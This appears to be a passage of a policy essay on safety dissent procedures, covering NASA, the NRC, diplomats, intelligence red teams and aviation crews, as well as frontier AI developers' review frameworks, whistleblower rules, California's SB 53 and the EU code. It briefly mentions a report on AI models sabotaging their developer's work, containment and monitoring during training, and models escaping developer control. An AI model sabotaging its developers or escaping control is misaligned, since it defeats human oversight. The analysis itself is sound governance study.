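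The two accounts are closer than they sound. TNW says nobody disputes that the work is divided among senior staff by subject. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. For a safety review, it matters more whether anyone still puts the findings together. A model might be slightly worrying in biology and slightly worrying in cybersecurity, and look dangerous only to someone who knows both findings. If every specialist reports to Jain, she could be that person, but all the bad news would then have to pass through her.

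The earlier inequality, in which a person speaks if q × b > c, helps separate the arguments for and against the July change. Chen's argument is about q, the chance that speaking makes a difference. A safety researcher who joins a project at the start can ask for a change in the training plan while the plan is still easy to change. If she first sees the model when it is finished, two weeks before launch, she can only ask for a delay, which executives are much less likely to grant. She will also know more about the model if she works beside the people building it.

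The critics' argument is about c, the personal cost of speaking. If a reviewer's manager is judged on getting the model finished, her serious objection makes trouble for the person who decides her next promotion. She also works every day with the people whose project she is criticising, a problem most judges would recognise. TNW notes another drawback of separate teams: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. This is again an argument about q, and companies with independent safety departments should take it seriously.

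Both effects could easily be real, and which one is stronger may depend on the size of the objection. Working inside research probably helps a safety researcher with small, early objections, such as asking for another test or a change to the training data. It probably hurts when her objection would stop a launch, because her early influence is then of little use and she needs to report to someone who doesn't lose by the delay. A company could try to get both benefits by placing safety staff in research teams for their daily work while someone outside research decides their pay and promotion and receives their objections. The court evidence suggests that the company should also look at their workload, since a reviewer with no time to spare may stay quiet wherever she works.

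Later events don't settle which effect was larger. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Evidently, someone inside the company could still raise an alarm and get a response. But OpenAI didn't say who made the decision, and a concern is easiest to raise when a model crosses a threshold the company has already written down. The new structure would face a harder test if one specialist noticed a danger that no threshold covers and their manager wanted to ship the model.

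## Dissent procedures in other hierarchical organisations

NASA has spent decades asking specialists whether dangerous missions are ready to launch. Its space shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them killed all seven people on board. Engineers were worried before both losses, and in each case an official inquiry established who had known what. Like executives at AI developers, NASA managers have to act on uncertain technical evidence while under schedule pressure to go ahead.

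### Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already distrusted the seals. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that a failure could cost lives.

The night before the launch was unusually cold, and in a telephone conference Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, Thiokol recommended launching. Allan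 McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting, and later testified that NASA managers had told him it wasn't his concern.

The Rogers Commission (1986), the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that the NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. The commission thought these officials would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known. The engineers had voiced their concern, but managers at Thiokol and Marshall overruled it and didn't pass it on to those officials. Encouraging engineers to be braver would therefore have achieved little.

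The engineers also made a weaker case that night than the evidence allowed. They discussed only the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol already had the records, but nobody on the call had made the comparison.

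A piece of insulating foam made a hole in the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up while re-entering the atmosphere on 1 February. While it was in orbit, the engineers assessing the strike asked for images of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. The manager in charge of the mission team stopped the request after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the images, though she hadn't asked the engineers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

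The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) said that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe without images. In *Group Judgments*, Sunstein quotes the board's finding that it was "difficult for minority and dissenting opinions to percolate up" through the hierarchy, and treats the accident as a failure to draw out what employees knew.

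That is a fair description of Rocha's email, and Columbia was mainly a case of an unvoiced concern. But nobody at NASA knew about the hole, because managers had overruled a request for evidence. Even if Rocha had sent his email, he could have reported only a suspicion, and somebody would still have had to order the images.

### Separate authority at NASA

The Columbia board recommended that an independent technical authority control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now separates the managers who run a programme from the engineering, safety and medical officials who judge its technical risks, and those officials have their own reporting line.

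NASA also has a formal dissent process. An employee can use it when she thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and serious enough for more senior managers to review. She and the people she disagrees with write down the facts and their positions together, and the next level of management decides. She can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Writing the document together should make it harder for a manager to weaken the objection before it reaches the next level.

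A later launch suggests what these changes can do. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery wasn't ready to fly, because foam might again come off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, approved the launch anyway. The two officials accepted his decision because the crew could have waited for rescue on the space station. Discovery came home safely. Unlike in 1986, the person who overruled the concern had heard it directly from the people who held it.

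In early 2009, engineers and safety officials objected to launching the space shuttle Discovery because part of a fuel-system valve had broken on an earlier flight and nobody knew how much damage a loose fragment might do. Managers delayed the launch for about a month while engineers ran tests and found a way to detect tiny cracks in the valves. Discovery then flew safely. NASA has since taught the episode as an example of good decision-making, though this is its assessment of its own conduct.

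### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets out in detail what happens when one of its employees disagrees with it. If she objects to a draft, she can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has settled its position, she can file a *differing professional opinion*. A handbook from the NRC (2023) describes the steps, with time goals in business days:

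| Step | Who acts | Time goal |
|---|---|---|
| Informal discussion | The employee and the managers concerned | None |
| Filing | Any employee or contractor, with a few exceptions | None |
| Screening | The programme's manager, who may also try to settle the matter | 10 days, plus 10 for a settlement |
| Review | A panel, normally of three people | 10 days to appoint it, 75 for its report |
| Decision | Usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document | 30 days |
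| Appeal | The agency's executive director or, for some offices, its commissioners | 15 days to file, 60 for a decision |

The employee has to say which position she disputes, how much it matters for safety, what could happen if the agency ignores her, and what it should do instead. She can't file anonymously, but a manager can file for her and withhold her name. She can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of them. No member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the position she disputes. The panel must ask her to agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for the one she raised.

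The procedure is weakest at the decision, because the panel only advises and the person who decides usually runs the office that the dissenter says is wrong. That person must give the dissenter a written decision with reasons. The decision on appeal is final, and contractors can't appeal. A case that goes to appeal can take more than ten months even if everyone meets the time goals, though senior managers can act at once if the danger seems immediate.

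Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 cases in about ten years, of which 24 had ended in a decision and one had been withdrawn. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, Harrison (2018) warned that a rise or fall in the number of cases doesn't show whether the procedure works. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and nobody can count the disagreements that staff settle in conversation.

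The people Harrison interviewed also broadly agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a respectable reason, but Sunstein argues for dissent on the different ground that it improves decisions.

Some panels do side with the employee. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, describes a staff member who argued that the NRC had sanctioned the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. The panel agreed that the agency had lacked justification. This dissenter thought the regulator was being too strict, so the procedure can also help people who think colleagues have overstated a problem.

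In a case with the opposite outcome, an employee objected after the NRC let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days with one of its emergency generators out of action. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, managers chose three members of the panel and only one came from the employee's list. A majority sided with management. The majority may have been right, but employees have little reason to trust the decision of a panel chosen mostly by managers.

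### Fear of reprisal at the NRC

The NRC has asked its staff about reprisals for decades. In a 1994 survey about the procedure, some employees called filing an objection "suicidal to your career". The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study with later figures:

| Share of staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
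| People can tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two figures rose a lot, but neither had changed significantly since 2009. In 2015, about 15% of staff said they wouldn't use the formal procedures, and 82% of them gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. So roughly one employee in eight ruled out a formal objection because of fear, even though the agency had written rules against reprisals and had spent years promoting them.

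People who had objected were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt shut out of work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. These surveys were small and recorded what respondents believed, and a poor review can have other causes. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings soon after refusing to concur with a document, but couldn't establish that the refusals were the reason.

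The procedure has also come under pressure to be faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argued, as Harrison's interviewees had, that the effort spent on an objection should match its importance for safety. In March 2026 the NRC revised its rules, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) says the aim was to significantly cut the time each case takes. This could help dissenters as well as managers, because a reply that comes after ten months is often useless. It could also make reviews less thorough, and the time saved is not enough to tell whether dissenters have benefited or reviews have got worse.

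Written objections can matter even after managers reject them, because outsiders may ask to see them. In a letter of 18 September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior members of the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked for every formal objection that staff had filed against the agency's current overhaul of its rules, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Managers who know that Congress may read their replies have a reason to write better ones. Staff may also write more cautiously, as the Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests.

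### The Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that staff could send disagreements over foreign policy straight to the department's leaders. In its rules, the department has long forbidden reprisals and promised a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. But no panel reviews the objection, and the department doesn't have to change its policy.

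Dissent by American diplomats often hasn't changed policy. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 colleagues protested at their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama didn't order them. After about a thousand State Department staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they should get with the programme or go.

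In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urging a faster evacuation. Kabul fell a month later.
Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read the cable and responded. The president had already decided to withdraw when the diplomats sent it, so they could influence little except the pace and planning of the evacuation.

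Leaders overruled these concerns. Many were also disputes about what the United States should want, which diplomats have no special claim to settle. The dissent channel does at least stop leaders from saying later that they were not told.

### Red teams in intelligence

American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies already had red teams, devil's advocacy and other methods for challenging such a conclusion. Sunstein quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 finding that the agencies didn't use these methods because they presumed so strongly that Iraq had active weapons programmes. If staff can choose when to use a red team, they will probably skip it when they all agree, which is when they most need it.

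The agencies did have dissenters. The Energy Department's experts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, not for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau wasn't persuaded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The official estimate of October 2002 printed both objections, and both turned out to be right. The agencies therefore got the nuclear question wrong partly because they overruled these objections. The Energy Department's experts knew more about enrichment than most of the analysts who outvoted them, but their dissent was easy to skip in a long document.

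Permanent units have a mixed record. The CIA's Red Cell, which writes unconventional analysis, was set up within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It therefore already existed when the agency misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its prevailing view after Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973, but Hamas still surprised it in 2023. A challenge can also make an assessment worse. In 1976, a group of outside experts called Team B argued that the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength were too low, and several of the group's claims about Soviet weapons proved badly exaggerated.

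These cases show that an agency can have a decision red team and still be confidently wrong. Single cases can't establish how often such units help, especially since surprises get more attention than correct forecasts.

### Speaking up and being heeded

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) measured both speaking up about hazards and listening to those who did. Inquiries usually say that somebody should have done one or the other, but rarely measure either. The researchers coded 14,128 remarks by captains and junior crew in transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 air accidents between 1962 and 2018. For each remark that raised a hazard, they checked whether the others acted on it, agreed, dismissed it or ignored it within the next three remarks.

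Somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. Colleagues responded well every time in 82 accidents, and repeatedly dismissed or ignored concerns in 33. On one flight that ended in a stall, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light on the ground. Crews responded better to concerns raised by captains than to those raised by junior crew.

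Crews may hold back more often than the two silent flights suggest. One remark by anyone, including the captain, counted as speaking up, and a crew member who mentioned one danger might have kept quiet about another. Many warnings also came too late. On a military flight on which 24 people died, the co-pilot pointed out a flock of birds and the captain agreed, but they had no time to avoid the birds.

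Noort and colleagues also found that junior crew raised fewer hazards on flights where others listened badly. The link was weak, accounting for less than 5% of the variation. Because the calculation compared whole flights, it can't show that being ignored made people go quiet. The finding does fit the earlier inequality, in which people have less reason to speak if they don't expect to change anything.

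Airlines began training crews in teamwork around 1980. In accidents after that, crews listened better but raised hazards less often. Perhaps crew members didn't need to repeat themselves because they were heard the first time. The training may also have worked best on flights that then landed safely, which the accident data would not include.

Newer work extends the finding about listening. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examines 45 flight-deck transcripts and concludes that crews who engage with a concern build a shared and accurate understanding of the danger. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analyses 412 incidents and finds that listening helped teams regain their understanding of the situation, which made the incidents less severe.

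Silence is probably more common at an AI developer than in a cockpit, because a pilot who says nothing may die within minutes, while an evaluator who softens a report faces no such danger. The results on listening seem more likely to carry over, since a busy manager can ignore a warning as easily as a busy captain can.

### What helped, and how disasters mislead

Well-documented cases of dissent changing a decision are rare, and the postponed launch of 2009 is the clearest here. The objectors' bosses weren't responsible for the launch date. The objectors spoke directly to the decision-makers before the decision, and the decision-makers expected proof that the shuttle was safe. The objectors could also point to tests that would help settle the question. The Cooper panel had some of these features, since its members had to be independent of the dispute and answer a written question. In 1986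 the objection never reached the officials who gave final approval, and in 2003 the engineers never got the images they had asked for.

This list comes from a handful of cases, and someone chose most of them for study because they ended badly. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 risky decisions and somebody objects to 300 of them. It goes ahead every time, and ten decisions end in disaster, nine of which drew an objection:

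| | Decisions | Disasters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody objected | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Nobody objected | 700 | 1 | 0.14% |

A decision that drew an objection was 21 times as likely to end in disaster as one that did not, so the objections were informative. But managers who gave way to every objection would have stopped 291 decisions that turned out fine in order to prevent nine disasters. That may be worthwhile if a disaster kills thousands of people and a delay lasts a week, but not if the delays are long and the disasters small. An inquiry into the ten disasters alone would find that managers had ignored a warning in nine of them, and would probably call the managers reckless, but it could not determine whether they should have given way to every objection.

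Thiokol's engineers had the same problem when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and the commission solved it by adding the flights without damage. An organisation could do the same by recording every serious objection, what managers did about it and what happened next, including when nothing went wrong. Harrison found that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration used only staff surveys to measure how well their dissent procedures worked. Surveys can show whether employees feel able to object, but not how often the objectors were right.

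## What company rules and the law provide for dissent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. These frameworks describe tests and safeguards in detail but give little guidance on what to do when reviewers disagree. None contains anything like the NRC's procedure, with its independent panel and written decision.

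### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's main review body is its Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group reads the test reports, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses the chair, whose decisions are final within the group. A member who wants another term therefore depends on the people whose plans she may have to oppose.

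The leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This sensibly keeps the group from blocking a model by never finishing its review. But it also lets the leadership approve a model without hearing the group's advice, much as officials approved Challenger's last launch without hearing that engineers opposed it. A narrower rule could let the leadership overrule the group only after reading its recommendation.

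The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions and demand reports, and the framework allows the board to reverse them. Directors are unlikely to use this power unless they know a decision was disputed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not promise to record a minority's view or send it to the committee. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

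In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of these rules. The company was still applying the existing framework in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, contains no dissent procedure either. But it commits the company to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This could help a dissenter, because showing that one of those conditions has come about is easier than persuading colleagues that they were wrong to release the model.

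At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to deploy a model. Under the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, they had to share a decision to deploy, along with the feedback they had received from staff and outside experts, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, also lists the board and the trust as the bodies that receive high-risk cases. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, so the 2025 text is a guide to its approach but not to all its current duties.

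Anthropic has also let some of its staff criticise a risk report in public. In October 2025, it published a report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, along with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety arguments. This role is close to that of a decision red team. Publication gives the reviewers a reason to be thorough, because outsiders can compare their criticisms with the report.

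Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve the plan. The framework's examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. On paper, the power to approve plans gives these councils a stronger role than advising would. But the framework does not specify which council acts in a given case, how its members reach a decision, or what happens to dissenting views.

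The table puts the same questions to each company's published rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers give their judgments before discussing them? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can a reviewer block a model? | The advisory group can't; guidelines from September 2026 propose vetoes over training runs | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; not stated what happens if they disagree | A council approves the plan; one member's power is not stated |
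| Does disagreement go on record and to the board? | The group's reasoning goes on record; minority views not stated | Staff feedback goes to the board and the trust | Not stated |
| Does an objector get a written reply? | Notice that the review has ended; the guidelines propose a reply to a "dissent report" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the company promise protection? | Yes, for concerns raised in good faith | Yes, for reports that it has broken the policy | Not in the framework, though Google's code of conduct bans retaliation |
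| May an objector speak to outsiders? | To authorities, without telling the company | Non-disparagement terms can't stop staff raising safety concerns publicly | Not stated |

A company may still do something marked "Not stated". For example, a chair may well ask reviewers for their views before a meeting without any rule requiring it, but a new chair can drop this practice without telling anyone. The empty first row is the easiest to fill, since collecting short written judgments before a meeting takes little time. Doing so also keeps the first speaker from influencing everyone else.

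### OpenAI's dissent report

OpenAI's proposal for its own training runs is much closer to Sunstein's advice. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

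A safety case is an argument for going ahead, so the people who write it have a reason to leave out awkward evidence. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI addresses this by having another team member write a dissent report. The report identifies weaknesses in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each can veto the training run.

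An assigned critic writes the dissent report, so Nemeth's doubts about devil's advocates apply here too. But the critic has to form her own estimate of the risk, and she may sincerely believe it. Her report will be less valuable if she is junior to the people she criticises, or if they choose her.

The vetoes affect a different problem. If the head of safety can stop a run, nobody can overrule her concern, at least at this stage. In an invented example, three reviewers each spot a dangerous run half the time and each wrongly object to a safe run one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many of them have to object:

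| Who must object to stop the run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, who decides alone | 50% | 10% |
| Two of the three | 50% | 3% |
| Any one of the three | 88% | 27% |

Individual vetoes therefore stop many more dangerous runs, but also many more safe ones. Whether that is a good trade may depend on whether a veto usually leads to a week of extra tests or ends the project. The gain would be smaller in practice than in the table, because real reviewers would all be reading the same safety case. A reviewer may also hesitate to veto a run that two senior colleagues support. And giving executives vetoes doesn't help if an engineer hasn't told any of them what she knows.

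凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the guidelines would also make senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to want problems found early, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents that will count against them. The effect depends on whether the company penalises the incident itself or a failure to report and deal with it.

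Two other proposals rely less on anyone's courage. A training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, and OpenAI would have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermined the safety case. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases, and auditors could check them. OpenAI said in September that it was still putting the guidelines into practice, so they can't yet count as settled rules.

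### Reviews at three stages

By November, OpenAI had set out when reviews should take place. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, when staff train and test it in a closed environment; internal deployment, when employees use it for real work; and external deployment, when the company offers it to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

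OpenAI's safeguards differ by stage. During research, it relies mainly on keeping the model in a closed environment and monitoring it, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on training alone to make a model safe. Once employees use the model outside that environment, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and puts more weight on how the model behaves. A reviewer who asks only whether the model is ready for the public would therefore miss the decision, made months earlier, to let employees use it outside the closed environment.

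Reviewing a model in stages gives a dissenter more than one chance to object. An engineer who loses an argument about internal use can raise it again before public release, when she may have evidence from colleagues who have used the model every day. Those colleagues may also have noticed things that no tester did, which makes it more useful to ask widely for concerns. But earlier approvals can also discourage dissent. If reviewers at the third stage see two earlier approvals and don't know how close those decisions were, they may defer to the earlier reviewers, as people do in an informational cascade. A record of earlier objections would make this less likely.

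The Safety Advisory Group has a fairly loose role in these reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, it may check the decision at each stage, and the board's committee oversees the process. Any employee can also nominate a safety incident for publication, whether or not it caused harm. If people disagree about publishing it, the advisory group, which the company's leadership appoints, decides and can therefore end the discussion.

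### Raising a concern outside the review

An employee who isn't part of a review, or who has lost the argument there, needs another way to be heard. OpenAI (2026) updated its Raising Concerns Policy in January. The policy covers employees, interns and contractors, bans retaliation, and offers an anonymous reporting line. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of company policy, from AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process. The two get quite different treatment:

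| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Within 2 business days, as a goal | No time given |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| News for the person who reported it | Normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no time given |
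| Formal investigation | Yes | No |

The question Compliance asks about a safety concern is a good one from Sunstein's point of view because it is about missing information. If the executives never saw a failed test, the team can make sure they see it. It can also take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. But if Compliance concludes that the right people have already considered the issue, the process ends. The process can therefore help with a concern that hasn't been voiced, but it isn't designed to reopen one that has been overruled. It also has no time goal, which matters when a launch is two weeks away.

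OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities because she spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, since a poor performer could otherwise protect herself by filing a concern. But most of the surveyed dissenters at the NRC reported poor performance reviews as a reprisal. An OpenAI employee in that position would have to show that the feedback was dishonest, which is hard when performance is a matter of opinion.

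Under the policy, staff can go to outside authorities, including Congress and regulators, without telling the company first. They have less freedom to talk to journalists and advocacy groups. In announcing the January update, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. In practice, evidence about an unreleased model will often count as a trade secret. OpenAI has since opened another route. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes protocols for outside assessors to talk to employees.

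Other developers have been less open. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI linked to a public whistleblowing policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. xAI had told the institute in July that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its employees. Anthropic has since become more open, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes OpenAI's January update as following similar steps at Anthropic.

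A published policy shows what employees are allowed to do and what managers have promised, but not whether anyone uses it, whether managers keep their promises, or whether a concern has ever changed a decision. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. If so, rewriting the policy would achieve less than explaining it to staff and telling them what happened to past concerns. Without identifying anyone, a developer could publish how many concerns it received in a year, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change.

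Promises are also hard to enforce. AIWI points out that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless it does so explicitly, and that American technology companies' contracts typically let them dismiss people at will. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure shows that keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. It doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people probably report internally first.

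### California's law

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has the most specific legal protection for AI staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

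SB 53 forbids these developers to punish or silence a covered employee who reports either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of the act itself

The law protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can take it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. This protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist.

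The definitions are narrow. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A model tester probably qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears something alarming probably doesn't. Contractors aren't covered. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

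SB 53 probably covers the test engineer in the water utility example, because she does safety testing. But to be protected, she would need good reason to believe that two successful attacks in a test amounted to a specific and substantial danger on that scale. If she merely thought the draft report was too optimistic, the law might not protect her. Many useful objections in a safety review are similarly early, uncertain, and about the quality of the evidence.

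She might be more likely to succeed with the second kind of report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI released a model without writing the justification it promises in its Frontier Governance Framework, an employee could report that as a violation of the act. Staff therefore have a reason to want a precisely worded framework, which a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep vague. An older California law also protects employees in general, not only safety staff, when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any state or federal law.

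Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for covered employees to report concerns. A person who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This requirement is stronger than the company rules in the earlier table because a qualifying concern has to reach the board even if every manager in between thinks it is mistaken.

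An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and, if she wins, to pay her legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act's transparency duties. That fine is small for these companies, but an investigation could do them far more damage.

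### The European code

The EU addresses the culture of an organisation as well as the treatment of individual whistleblowers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one:

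- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks
- people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks

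This list fits Sunstein's argument better than SB 53 does, because it covers ordinary disagreement as well as grave danger. It also covers whether employees use reporting channels, not only whether they are allowed to, so a company with an excellent reporting line that nobody calls would fail one of the indicators.

However, the indicators are examples, so a company can argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them. Its full internal framework may also contain procedures that outsiders never see, since the code requires it to publish only a summary. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A poor risk culture would be much harder to prove than a failure to file a report, so fines on this ground alone seem unlikely.

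Individuals have firmer rights under the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. An organisation with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An engineer in Dublin therefore has a legal right to a reply by a set deadline, while OpenAI's own policy sets none.

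The directive also protects some public disclosures, and the European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the main circumstances. An employee may be protected if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. But she must be reporting a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect an employee who objects to a lawful release because she thinks it is unwise.

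### The bill in Congress

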